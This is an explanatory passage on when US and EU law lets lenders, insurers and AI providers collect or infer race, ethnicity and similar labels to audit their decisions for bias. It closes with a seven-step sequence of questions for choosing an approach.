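US lenders face different rules for different loans. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. Lenders may still ask some questions whose answers can reveal protected traits. For example, a form may offer a choice of "Ms., Miss, Mr., or Mrs." if it makes clear that a title is optional, and a lender may ask about alimony payments, which can reveal marital status.

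One exception lets a lender ask applicants for the label to test its own compliance with the law. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or their refusal. The Federal Reserve created this exception in 2003 while keeping the general ban on asking. A lender may therefore be able to collect true labels for an audit lawfully, although the test must meet further conditions.

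For loans to buy or refinance a main home, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to ask for the applicant's ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline to answer. If they do, and the lender has met them or seen them by video, it must record their ethnicity, race and sex from their appearance or surname as far as it can. It must also warn applicants that it will do this.

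The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires small-business lenders to collect labels, in the form of data on the owners of firms that apply for credit, and to keep them where feasible from the staff who decide on applications. The CFPB revised its rule for this requirement in 2026, and lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

Whether lenders may infer the label is less settled. Regulation B restricts what lenders may ask, and several lenders' representatives wanted the CFPB to confirm in its 2026 rule that lenders could still use proxies to estimate the racial mix of their applicants. They said lenders needed these estimates because other laws still cover disparate impact. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws, but it did not prohibit the practice. A lender that used inferred race to change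 its decisions, not just to measure them, could still be accused of acting on race.

Insurance regulators are more open to inference. According to Xin and colleagues, Colorado's draft rules on testing and New York's circular letter both contemplate insurers inferring race with accepted statistical methods if they have no direct data. Xin and colleagues warn regulators not to treat the inferred label as a simple substitute for the real one.

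In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, but not to data on sex or age. An organisation can therefore audit for differences between men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to audit by ethnic origin.

Inferring the label does not avoid this requirement. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to be published online. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, which could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. The court held that data that indirectly reveal such information also receive special protection. An auditor who uses surnames to infer ethnic origin is in a similar position, and arguably a clearer one, because the auditor intends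 to make the inference.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act provides a legal basis for some audits by allowing providers of high-risk AI systems to process specially protected data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that this permission rests on a substantial public interest, so a provider does not need consent. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the protected data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it after correcting the bias.

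The permission in the original Act covers only companies that develop high-risk systems, so it excludes a bank that buys a credit-scoring model and wants to audit it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. An organisation that only the proposed version would cover has to check which version is in force before relying on the permission.

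### A sequence of questions

The law and the organisation's own circumstances rule out some options, so it makes sense to settle the questions in this order:

1. Does the law require the organisation to ask for the label? If so, as for a US mortgage lender, it should collect the label in the required form and keep it away from individual decisions as far as the rules allow.
2. Would anyone act on the result? If nobody has the authority to change the system, a label brings privacy risks and no benefit. The organisation should settle who is responsible before it collects or infers anything.
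3. May the organisation ask for the label in order to test its system? If not, it should go to question 6.
4. Would enough people answer, whatever their group and whatever decision they received? A small trial can show whether response rates differ between approved and refused applicants or between areas. If people would not answer the organisation but would answer someone else, a trusted third party or an encrypted check is the better choice. If they would answer nobody, it should go to question 6.
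5. Can the organisation keep the answers away from the people and models that make decisions? If so, voluntary self-report from a random sample is usually enough for a large group, with extra people from small ones. If not, it should again use a third party or an encrypted check.
6. May the organisation infer the label, and does it know enough about how it makes decisions to choose an estimator? If both answers are yes, it can infer totals, delete the individual probabilities and report a range instead of a single figure. It should not use the inferred labels to decide about individuals.
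7. If none of these options is open, the organisation has to stay blind. It can still use an outside dataset with true labels to test what its features reveal, and swap names or other cues to see whether its decisions change. It cannot claim to know that it treats the groups equally.
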